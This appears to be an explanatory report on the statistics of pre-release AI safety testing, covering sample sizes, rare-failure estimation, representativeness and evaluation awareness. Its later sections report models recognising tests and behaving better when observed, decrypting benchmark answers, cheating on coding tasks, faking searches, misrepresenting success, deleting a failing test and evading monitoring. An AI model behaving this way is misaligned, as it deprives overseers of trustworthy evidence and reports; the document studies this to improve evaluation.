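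If the worrying failure rate is 0.1%, a model that bad would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and a model half as bad would pass them all 77% of the time. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.77, so someone who thought the two models equally likely before the test should now put the chance of the worse one at about 44%. If the worrying rate is 1%, the ratio is 0.07 and the chance falls from 50% to about 7%. A clean run on this benchmark is therefore good evidence against a 1% failure rate but very weak evidence against a 0.1% rate.

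The effect of a single failure also depends on the failure rates being compared. At the lower rates, one failure in 520 prompts raises the odds that the model is the worse one by about half. At the higher rates, one failure counts in the model's favor, because a model that fails 1% of the time would be expected to fail about five times.

Kaur then supposes that nobody can run more than 100,000 tests. If the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean run cannot halve the odds that the tested model is the worse one. At a rate of 1.4 in 100,000, the worse model would pass every test 25% of the time and the better one 50% of the time.

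Kaur presents this as an impossibility result, but it depends on the model used for comparison and the number of tests. Against a model that never fails, the same clean run would cut the odds to a quarter. OpenAI has also already gone well past 100,000, analyzing about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). Still, a million tests would only lower the boundary to 1.4 in a million, and halving the odds is a weak standard. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay should want the odds to fall a hundredfold. By Kaur's calculation, that takes 915 clean tests if the worrying rate is 1%, and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

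A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones can provide far more evidence than extra prompts. Suppose a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, would succeed in 90% of its campaigns against a dangerous model and 10% of those against an acceptable one. If it runs one campaign and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If testers instead used single prompts, and a dangerous model failed on 0.1% of them and an acceptable one on 0.05%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean tests. But if the red team would also succeed in 85% of its campaigns against an acceptable model, one failed campaign would reduce the odds by only a third.

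Kaur's success rates are illustrative, not measured. To measure the first, a developer would have to have the red team test a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability. The second rate is even harder to measure, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable. The developer must also count each whole campaign as one trial, even when an expert sends 100 prompts, each building on the last reply.

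### Proving that a capability is absent

To show that a model can do something dangerous, an evaluator need only get it to do so once. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses a one-sided test for the opposite conclusion. The evaluator starts by assuming that the model succeeds at the dangerous task at least as often as some threshold rate, and drops that assumption only if the results would be improbable under it. If a developer runs too few trials, the result is therefore inconclusive rather than favorable.

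A test's power is the chance that an acceptable model passes it. Power matters to developers because a short test can fail a good model by bad luck. If the threshold is a 1% rate of dangerous successes and the model's true rate is 0.1%, the model has only a 74% chance of getting through 299 trials without one. A plan of 1,000 trials that allows up to four successes is just as strict about the threshold, and it would pass this model more than 99% of the time.

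Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose using a sequential test to reduce the number of trials. The evaluator checks the accumulated evidence as results come in and stops once it is strong enough, under a rule that accounts for the repeated checking. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average.

Testing several capabilities at once may require a statistical correction. If a model has ten dangerous capabilities, each at its threshold rate, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the model, the chance of at least one false all-clear is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the ten tests, which raises the number of clean trials needed for a 1% threshold from 299 to 528 per capability. A developer needs this correction if it will publish ten separate findings, but not if it blocks release unless the model passes all ten tests, because a model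 with even one dangerous capability would still have to pass the test for that capability.

When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials for the thresholds implied by their policy claims. Kaur found similar shortfalls in an audit of eight public test suites. Seven had the 299 prompts needed for a 1% ceiling, but even the largest, with 2,100, had too few for 0.1%. Comparing two models takes even more prompts. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,700 for each model.

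### Ten versions of the same question

So far every test has counted as a separate piece of evidence. In practice, evaluators often write a few templates and produce many variations of each. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds less information than the first. DeepMind's nine situational-awareness tests that all involved a configuration file had the same weakness.

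Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of tests in a cluster, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always identical. The effective sample size is the number of tests divided by the design effect.

Suppose 520 prompts consist of 52 templates with ten versions each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. The ceiling on the failure rate after a clean run is then about 1.1% instead of 0.57%. If ρ were 1, the 520 prompts would be equivalent to only 52 independent tests, and the ceiling would be 5.6%. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in the zero-failure formula is only an approximation, and recommends reporting an interval from a model that includes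 the clustering.

The correction is hard to apply to a clean run because, with no failures to examine, the evaluator can't tell whether failures cluster. The evaluator has to estimate ρ from earlier models that did fail, or assume a cautious value.

Repeated answers to one prompt are also a cluster. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts drew a response that graders judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of them were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that lead to a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

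Repetition is still worth doing, because one answer per prompt can miss many harmful answers. When Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to the open model Llama-3.1-8B, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully on a single try. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Wording also mattered, since an ordinary paraphrase raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes from roughly one in 8 million to 28%. Neither new prompts nor repeated tries can fully replace the other, so an evaluator with a fixed budget has to divide it between them.

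### Looking for failures too rare to sample

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. Williams and colleagues set their detection threshold at about 0.003%, which is the zero-failure bound for 100,000 conversations. For much rarer failures, they suggest sampling risky cases more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling.

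Suppose 1% of a chatbot's conversations concern medication, and the testers suspect that these are the dangerous ones. They test 5,000 medication conversations and 5,000 others, and find 50 failures in the first group and none in the second. A 1% failure rate in 1% of conversations means that medication failures occur in about 0.01% of all conversations. This sample measures the medication failure rate much more precisely than a simple random sample of 10,000, which would have included about 100 medication conversations and perhaps one failure. But the 5,000 clean tests only put an upper limit of 0.06% on the failure rate in the other conversations, which could therefore contribute up to about six times as many failures as medication does. To calculate an overall failure rate, the testers also have to know that medication makes up 1% of use.

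A test method that finds many failures may still estimate their rate poorly. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a small model that classifies text as positive or negative. Choosing cases that the model seemed likely to get wrong revealed up to 85 errors in 200 tests, compared with about 17 by random sampling. Yet simple random sampling was among the better methods for estimating accuracy, and one of the methods that found the most errors was among the worst. The model was wrong about 8% to 11% of the time, so the experiment provides little evidence about failures that occur once in a million cases.

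Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition would. The method requires a judge that recognizes harmful answers and access to the model's weights, which outside testers seldom have for the leading commercial models. It estimates how likely a given question is to draw a harmful answer, but not how often people will ask that question.

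Adaptive testing searches for rare failures in stages. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) scores each response for severity, keeps the prompts with the worst scores, generates similar prompts that score at least as badly, and repeats. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach the worst thousandth of prompts. If a fifth of those produce responses severe enough to count as dangerous, the estimated failure rate is one in 5,000. The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations.

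Those estimates concern runaway length and repetition, which come in degrees. A failure that gives no warning, such as one triggered only by an exact password, would have no intermediate degrees for the stages to follow. The researchers also drew the prompts from an artificial distribution they built with a second language model, and they caution that the results do not estimate how often anything happens in real use.

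A developer can also extrapolate from the worst results it has seen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each test query's probability of producing a harmful answer, takes the ten highest, and fits a line to predict how much worse the worst query will be in a larger set. When the method used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is impressive for so few tests, but it means that when the forecast is 1%, the true value could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time. The method works only if the test queries come from the same distribution as real use and the pattern among the worst results continues beyond the data. A new kind of query could break either condition.

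If a dangerous task has several steps, testers can test each step separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes a published test in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten tries at each of four steps. At 97.5% confidence, the worst case for the whole task is a success rate of about 8.8% at each step, which makes the probability of four successes in a row about one in 17,000. Forty tests of the whole task could not establish a limit nearly that low.

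How much use that covers depends on whether the model loses its progress after a mistake. If every mistake sends it back to the start, the 40 clean results support a chance of finishing of at most 1% over at least 169 attempts at individual steps. If it keeps its progress, they support that limit for only ten attempts. The multiplication also assumes that there is no shortcut and that success at one step does not make success at the next more likely than the tests suggested. That is a lot to assume, because a model that has just solved one hard step may well be in a better position to solve the next.

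All these methods look for failures that the testers can describe. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. If new kinds keep turning up late in testing, more probably remain. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as it is low enough.

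On a set of real coding sessions with 538 kinds of failure, it took about 3,000 labeled sessions to bring the bound down to 10% at 95% confidence. With no failures, 29 tests would have been enough for a 10% bound. Automated labeling cut the number of labels that had to be checked to about 900, but raised the number of sessions to almost 9,000. Developers can test some kinds of session more heavily than others, but only if they know how the mix differs from real use and the difference stays within a fixed limit.

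### Lessons from cars and aircraft

Makers of automated cars faced the same problem earlier. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, explain that showing a car is safe by driving it on the road would take millions or billions of miles. The industry prefers to test cars in dangerous scenarios, often in simulation, which finds faults faster. But even if a car passes every scenario, testers can't work out its crash rate unless they also know how often each scenario occurs on the road.

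Software engineers distinguish testing to find faults from testing to decide whether a product is ready. The second requires an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs," each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A hundred such bugs would together cause about one failure in 50 years, while a single bug that causes a failure every five years would cause ten in the same period. A red team that has found and fixed 100 problems may therefore have made a model only slightly safer.

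That comparison is weaker for widely used systems. A bug that makes a single machine fail about once every 5,000 years would cause about one failure a day across 1.8 million machines, and an attacker who discovered it could trigger it on purpose. For an AI model used a billion times a day, rare faults can be worth fixing even if they barely affect the average failure rate.

Aviation sets a much stricter target. According to Levy and Perl's *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers therefore rely heavily on how they built the software. The DO-178 standard requires a development process that others can trace from start to finish, and Levy and Perl report no commercial crash attributed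 to a failure of software that met it.

Levy and Perl propose that regulators choose an acceptable failure probability for an AI system and the range of inputs it covers, and that a statistical test then check whether the system meets it. Developers now mostly choose this threshold themselves. But the test measures failures caused by random disturbances, not deliberate attacks. It also assumes that the model's scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical adjustment, which Levy and Perl acknowledge is not always true. No test can establish a failure probability as low as one in a billion without assumptions like these or an enormous number of trials.

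AI developers can learn from far more use than aircraft makers can. A chatbot with a billion uses a day handles three million in under five minutes, although somebody still has to judge the answers, and any failures among them have already reached users. The count may also have to start again with each new version. Zhao and colleagues point out that a software update can change a car's failure rate, so miles driven before the update may be weak evidence of the current rate.

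## Do the tests resemble the uses they stand for?

Developers can rarely draw their tests at random from real use, although the previous section assumed the bank had. Researchers write many test prompts themselves and choose others for their difficulty. A confidence interval from such a test applies to other prompts of the same kind, not to what customers will ask.

In an OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues tried to forecast whether each kind of misbehavior would become more or less common when a new model replaced an old one. For misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts based on real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave got the direction right 54% of the time. Forecasts based on an ordinary sample of conversations did so 92% of the time. This may be partly because a prompt chosen for making one model misbehave will often cause less misbehavior in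 the next, whether or not the next model is safer in general. Difficult prompts are still a good way to look for severe failures, but they give poor estimates of how common failures are.

### Asking a model what it would do

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model how it would act. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are a poor guide to behavior. In one test it cites, the model plays a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or follow the parents' instructions. A model that chooses to follow the instructions shows that it knows what a good babysitter does, but not that it would act that way.

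Developers increasingly deploy models as agents. Software called a scaffold gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and lets it act over many steps. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe four ways in which this differs from answering a questionnaire:

- **Inputs.** A questionnaire might tell a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and ask what it would do. An agent working at the company would have to pick this up from one email among lunch plans and a fire safety policy.
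- **Outputs.** A questionnaire usually offers a few answers. An agent can combine any actions its tools allow, and each may look harmless by itself.
- **Interaction.** An agent sees the results of its actions and adjusts, so one mistake can lead to others.
- **Processing.** The scaffold may make the model plan, reason at length or consult stored notes.

They also point out that models often answer differently when someone rewords a scenario without changing its meaning. If the answers are predictions of what the model would do, at least one of them must be wrong.

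Some of the evidence Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite concerns ability rather than safety. For example, a model with tools answered 27.3% of the questions in one dataset correctly, while a similar model without tools managed 3.9%. Other experiments they cite bear more directly on safety. Models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety training). In another experiment, standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary. It shows that a model's actions can differ from its answers, but not how often.

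Testing agents directly would be better, but a developer would still have to choose a scaffold for the test. Customers and other companies build most of the scaffolds in which a widely sold model is used, and a model that behaves well in one may not behave well in another.

### How agents get their scores

Most agent tests record only whether the agent passed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer, looks things up in a database and has to follow the airline's policy.

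The researchers found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy the agent had received. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and another eight had database or grading errors. On average, the models succeeded in all five attempts on 20.8% of all the tasks and 40.0% of the sound ones. Those averages imply that they did so on under 2% of the flawed tasks, so half of the test provided almost no information about the agents. The researchers began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they were less likely to find errors that made a task too easy.

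Even a correct score may not predict how well an agent handles real customers. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores overall, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline with unusually persistent customers would therefore fare much worse with GPT-4 Turbo. Thirteen tasks are too few to measure that ratio precisely, but enough to show that two models with similar scores can fail for different reasons.

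A similar problem affects programming tests. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-Bench, a widely used coding benchmark.

### Measuring the distance

If a developer knows what mix of uses to expect, it can calculate how far its tests are from that mix. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, do this for automated cars. They describe each driving scenario by weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. With two values for each, there are 2⁵ = 32 categories. They then compare each category's share of the tests with its share of real driving, using the total variation distance:

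D = ½ × Σ |share of tests − share of real use|

The sum covers all the categories. D is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they share no categories. Nobody knows the true mix of driving conditions exactly, so the method gives a range for D, which narrows with more driving data.

If the system fails equally often in tests and in real use within each category, its overall failure rate in use can exceed its rate in the tests by at most the distance, D. If 5% of the bank's test conversations are in Spanish, compared with 10% of its customers' conversations, D is 0.05. The bank's 2,000 clean tests put a ceiling of 0.15% on the leak rate for the tested mix, but the mismatch could add up to five percentage points. A million clean tests would lower the ceiling to 0.0003%, but the mismatch could still add up to five points.

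That is the worst case, in which the chatbot leaks in every additional Spanish conversation. The bank can get a much better estimate by estimating the leak rate separately for each language and weighting each rate by that language's share of actual use. This only works for categories the bank has tested. If a third of customers write in Spanish and none of the tests are in Spanish, the bank has no Spanish leak rate to weight.

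The method is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot because, unlike driving, chatbot use has no standard categories. Sorting uses by 20 yes-or-no features would produce more than a million categories. A small distance also shows only that the tests match real use in the recorded features.

### Uses that change or do not exist yet

The mix of uses also changes after release. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT week by week. For the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also changing ChatGPT's instructions during this time, so the researchers could not tell how much of the variation came from users. Whatever the cause, a test run at release to support a safety case may go out of date even if nobody changes the model.

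Some uses, such as conversations about a product that nobody has built yet, do not exist when the tests take place, so a developer cannot sample them. Ziosi and colleagues write that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, especially since a model's abilities depend on prompts, connected tools and the other systems it works with.

OpenAI encountered this with a model that could work on its own for long periods. After a series of incidents while its own staff were using the model, OpenAI paused internal deployment and turned the failures into new tests. It says tests should match the mix and length of real tasks, and that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behavior in use. This is a sensible way to keep tests up to date, but each test is written only after at least one failure.

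### Can models tell that they are being tested?

Even a test with the right mix of topics can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Some measure it by asking a model whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. Others search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or its internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test.

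Williams and colleagues applied three measures to OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate run of the model classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that it is in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how someone is overseeing or grading it | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

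The classifier relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or seeking help with schoolwork. The large gap between the first two rows shows that a model may be able to recognize a test without mentioning it, or perhaps without considering the question unless someone asks.

The measures also vary a lot between models and tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (May 2026), which covers tests of whether models exploit loopholes in their instructions, reports that models very rarely mentioned being tested, but adds that they were probably sometimes aware of it without writing it down.

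Newer models generally show more awareness that they are being tested. Bharadwaj describes research by Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute in which newer open-weight models mentioned being tested more often. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this finding to Neo Research and reports that the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

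Anthropic examines its models' internal activity, as well as their output, for signs that they recognize tests. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effect on the model's behavior had so far been modest. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the system card, or report of test results, for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model as of November. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavior audits, a judge connected internal signs of awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema rightly objects that Anthropic did not say whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

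Anthropic withheld the full results of tests of whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone. According to its explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model often wrote that the scenarios were tests. They were all variations on three stories, so Anthropic suspected that the model recognized them even when it didn't say so. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in real situations.

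Awareness of being tested can spoil tests of ability too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a public web-search benchmark while taking it and decrypted the answers.

### What a model does when it thinks it is a test

Models that mention being tested often behave better, but this alone does not show that awareness improves their behavior, because a crude scenario may be both easy to recognize as a test and easy to refuse. Researchers therefore change how aware a model is of being tested and check whether its behavior changes.

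*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several of these experiments, and their results are mixed. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on one safety benchmark. But Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found only a small effect when they added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of open-weight models. Written remarks may also be the wrong thing to change. In another experiment in the review, models trained on documents about how safety tests work scored as safer without ever mentioning that they were being tested.

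Other experiments change the model's internal activity. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card reporting that suppressing an internal signal that the model is being tested moderately increased misaligned behavior, while random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These experiments are harder to dismiss than the correlations, although the signal may affect more than the model's belief that it is being tested.

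To check whether their methods detect hidden test awareness, researchers need a model that they already know has it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that other researchers can use for this check, trained to react to signs of a test without mentioning them in its reasoning.

The newest models may react more strongly to being told that a task is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a programming task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a sentence that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. These figures come from a single task, and peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative.

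Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tasks were long, and the agents had to decide how to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, with the correct purpose and an incorrect one having opposite effects. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might continue despite a warning that it would otherwise respect.

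A model can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the live systems of real organizations. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which covers four such incidents, judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic has also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests left it more uncertain. Its August 2026 risk report had already discussed this change.

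### A precise estimate of the wrong rate

A larger sample does not correct for evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it classifies as tests and 5% of those it classifies as real. Suppose also that it correctly classifies 99% of tests and misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests.

- In tests, it misbehaves (0.99 × 1%) + (0.01 × 5%) = 1.04% of the time.
- In real use, it misbehaves (0.05 × 1%) + (0.95 × 5%) = 4.8% of the time.

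The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4% to 1.7% with 1,000 tests, and from 1.02% to 1.06% with a million. Both intervals miss the true rate, and the larger sample makes the wrong answer look more certain, as the 2.4 million replies to the *Literary Digest* poll did.

A developer could correct the estimate if it knew the size of the bias. But Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that even the direction of the bias can depend on the purpose a model infers for a particular test, so a correction that worked for one model or test could make another estimate worse.

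### Replaying real conversations

The main remedy is to test models on what people have actually asked. OpenAI calls its version deployment simulation. It works in five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and removes identifying details.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. Other models search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior and count the known kinds.
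5. After release, OpenAI makes the same counts on real traffic and compares them with the forecast.

The last step sets this method apart from most evaluations, because it shows afterwards whether the tests were representative.

Williams and colleagues tried it on releases in the GPT-5 series. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI later observed. The replayed conversations also seldom looked like tests. For GPT-5.2, all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use, whereas on conventional tests they had been from seven to more than a thousand times as high as in real use.

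A much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, did about as well overall. It was closer to the actual rate for nine of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the replays were closer for the other 11. The replays did better on the kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where they were closer for eight of 11. A developer most needs to know about those changes before a release.

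The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking," in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the replay software and the real product. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, the results still differed from real use. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product's environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. A test that uses real prompts can therefore still produce inaccurate forecasts if the rest of its setup is artificial.

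Agents are harder to test realistically because they read and change files, run programs and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only connections, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

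OpenAI has since used the method on a newer agent, GPT-6 Astra. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Weaker detection could explain part of that drop. Williams and colleagues note that graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to recognize deception, and OpenAI says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI also lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its tests and now monitors all of Astra's tool use for misalignment when outside customers use the model.

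### What replays miss

Replays still miss failures too rare to appear in the sample, and they cannot cover requests that people won't make until a model can do something new. For example, a model that can run a laboratory instrument will get questions that nobody asked its predecessor. The method also replaces only one reply, so it doesn't show how the conversation would continue with the new model. The researchers did not find that simulating more turns improved their forecasts for chat much, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's concern about long interactions is mainly about agents.

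The sampling frame has gaps too. The ChatGPT study sampled only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, software that outside developers had built on the models, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats, which the news organizations suing OpenAI suspected contained a disproportionate share of copying.

### Whose conversations?

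These gaps partly protect privacy. OpenAI automatically removes account details and other identifying information before it replays a conversation, and publishes only overall rates. It also has AI judges search past conversations for signs that users were becoming upset, again only where users' settings allow it. Still, someone who agreed to help improve ChatGPT may not have expected an unreleased model to answer their old question about a divorce or an illness, or another model to search the conversation for problems.

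Excluding users who choose not to share their data can make the sample less representative. Suppose 20% of users opt out, perhaps because they discuss more sensitive things, and the model fails in 0.03% of their conversations compared with 0.01% of everyone else's. The true failure rate is then (0.2 × 0.03%) + (0.8 × 0.01%) = 0.014%, which is 40% higher than the rate estimated from the replays. OpenAI could ask a random group of these users for permission to replay a few conversations, but those who agreed might differ from those who refused.

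Privacy also keeps outsiders from checking the results, since developers usually can't share their users' conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. They replayed 100,000 conversations for each of three models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. An outside evaluator could use such forecasts to spot large problems, but not to confirm a developer's claim that a failure rate had fallen by a third.

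Outsiders can also study real sessions. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents, from a public dataset and from the research organization Transluce's own work. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of the sessions and evaded monitoring in around 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a software test that it could not get to work, then reported that it had converted the set of tests. Because the sessions were real work, the study did not depend on agents believing that a simulated task was real. But programmers whose sessions are in a public dataset may not be typical, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

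## What would the courts' tests require of a safety case?

Suppose a developer has solved the problems in the previous section. It draws 10,000 tests at random from real use, the model cannot distinguish them from ordinary requests, and the graders find no failures. The tests reflect the mix of real use, so 9,000 are consumer chat, 800 are coding, 190 are medical advice and 10 are laboratory automation, in which the model sends commands to instruments. With no failures in 10,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03% at 95% confidence. The developer writes in its safety case that the model fails in no more than 0.03% of uses and is safe to release in all four contexts.

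No published work seems to apply the courts' sampling tests to a safety case. The nearest work concerns other kinds of evidence. For example, *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) applies the *Daubert* factors to watermarks, the hidden signals that identify content as AI-made, and finds that their critical weakness is unstable or unknown error rates. The analysis below is therefore inferred from court decisions, and a judge might reason differently.

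### Could one laboratory rely on the sample?

In *Tyson Foods*, the U.S. Supreme Court let a sample prove a whole group's claims because each worker could have used it when suing alone. The equivalent of that worker is a single customer, such as a laboratory deciding whether to let the model run its instruments. The laboratory has little reason to care how the model behaves in consumer chat. If each kind of customer looks only at the tests of its own kind of use, the ceilings are very different:

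| Context | Clean tests | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 9,000 | 0.03% |
| Coding | 800 | 0.37% |
| Medical advice | 190 | 1.6% |
| Laboratory automation | 10 | 26% |

A model that ruined 26% of laboratory runs would still pass ten tests in a row 5% of the time. Laboratory automation is one use in 1,000, so those failures would amount to only 0.026% of all use, and the developer's claim about average performance could still be true.

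The experts at Storm Lake avoided this problem by using a separate average for the kill department.

*Tyson* requires less evidence, because a court asks only what a reasonable jury could find. If someone starts out considering every failure rate equally plausible, then after 190 clean medical tests they would see about an 85% chance that the medical failure rate is below 1%, which might well satisfy the ordinary civil standard. After ten clean laboratory tests, they would see only about a 10% chance that the laboratory failure rate is below 1%.

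A customer can also belong to several groups at once. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022) describes a long debate among legal scholars about which "reference class" to use when estimating a probability for one person. Suppose 12 of the 190 medical tests concern children. A children's clinic that relies on those 12 gets a ceiling of 22%, and one whose patients mostly speak Spanish may find no relevant tests. The developer has to stop dividing customers into smaller groups at some point, and it makes sense to stop when it has no reason to expect the model to behave differently for a smaller group.

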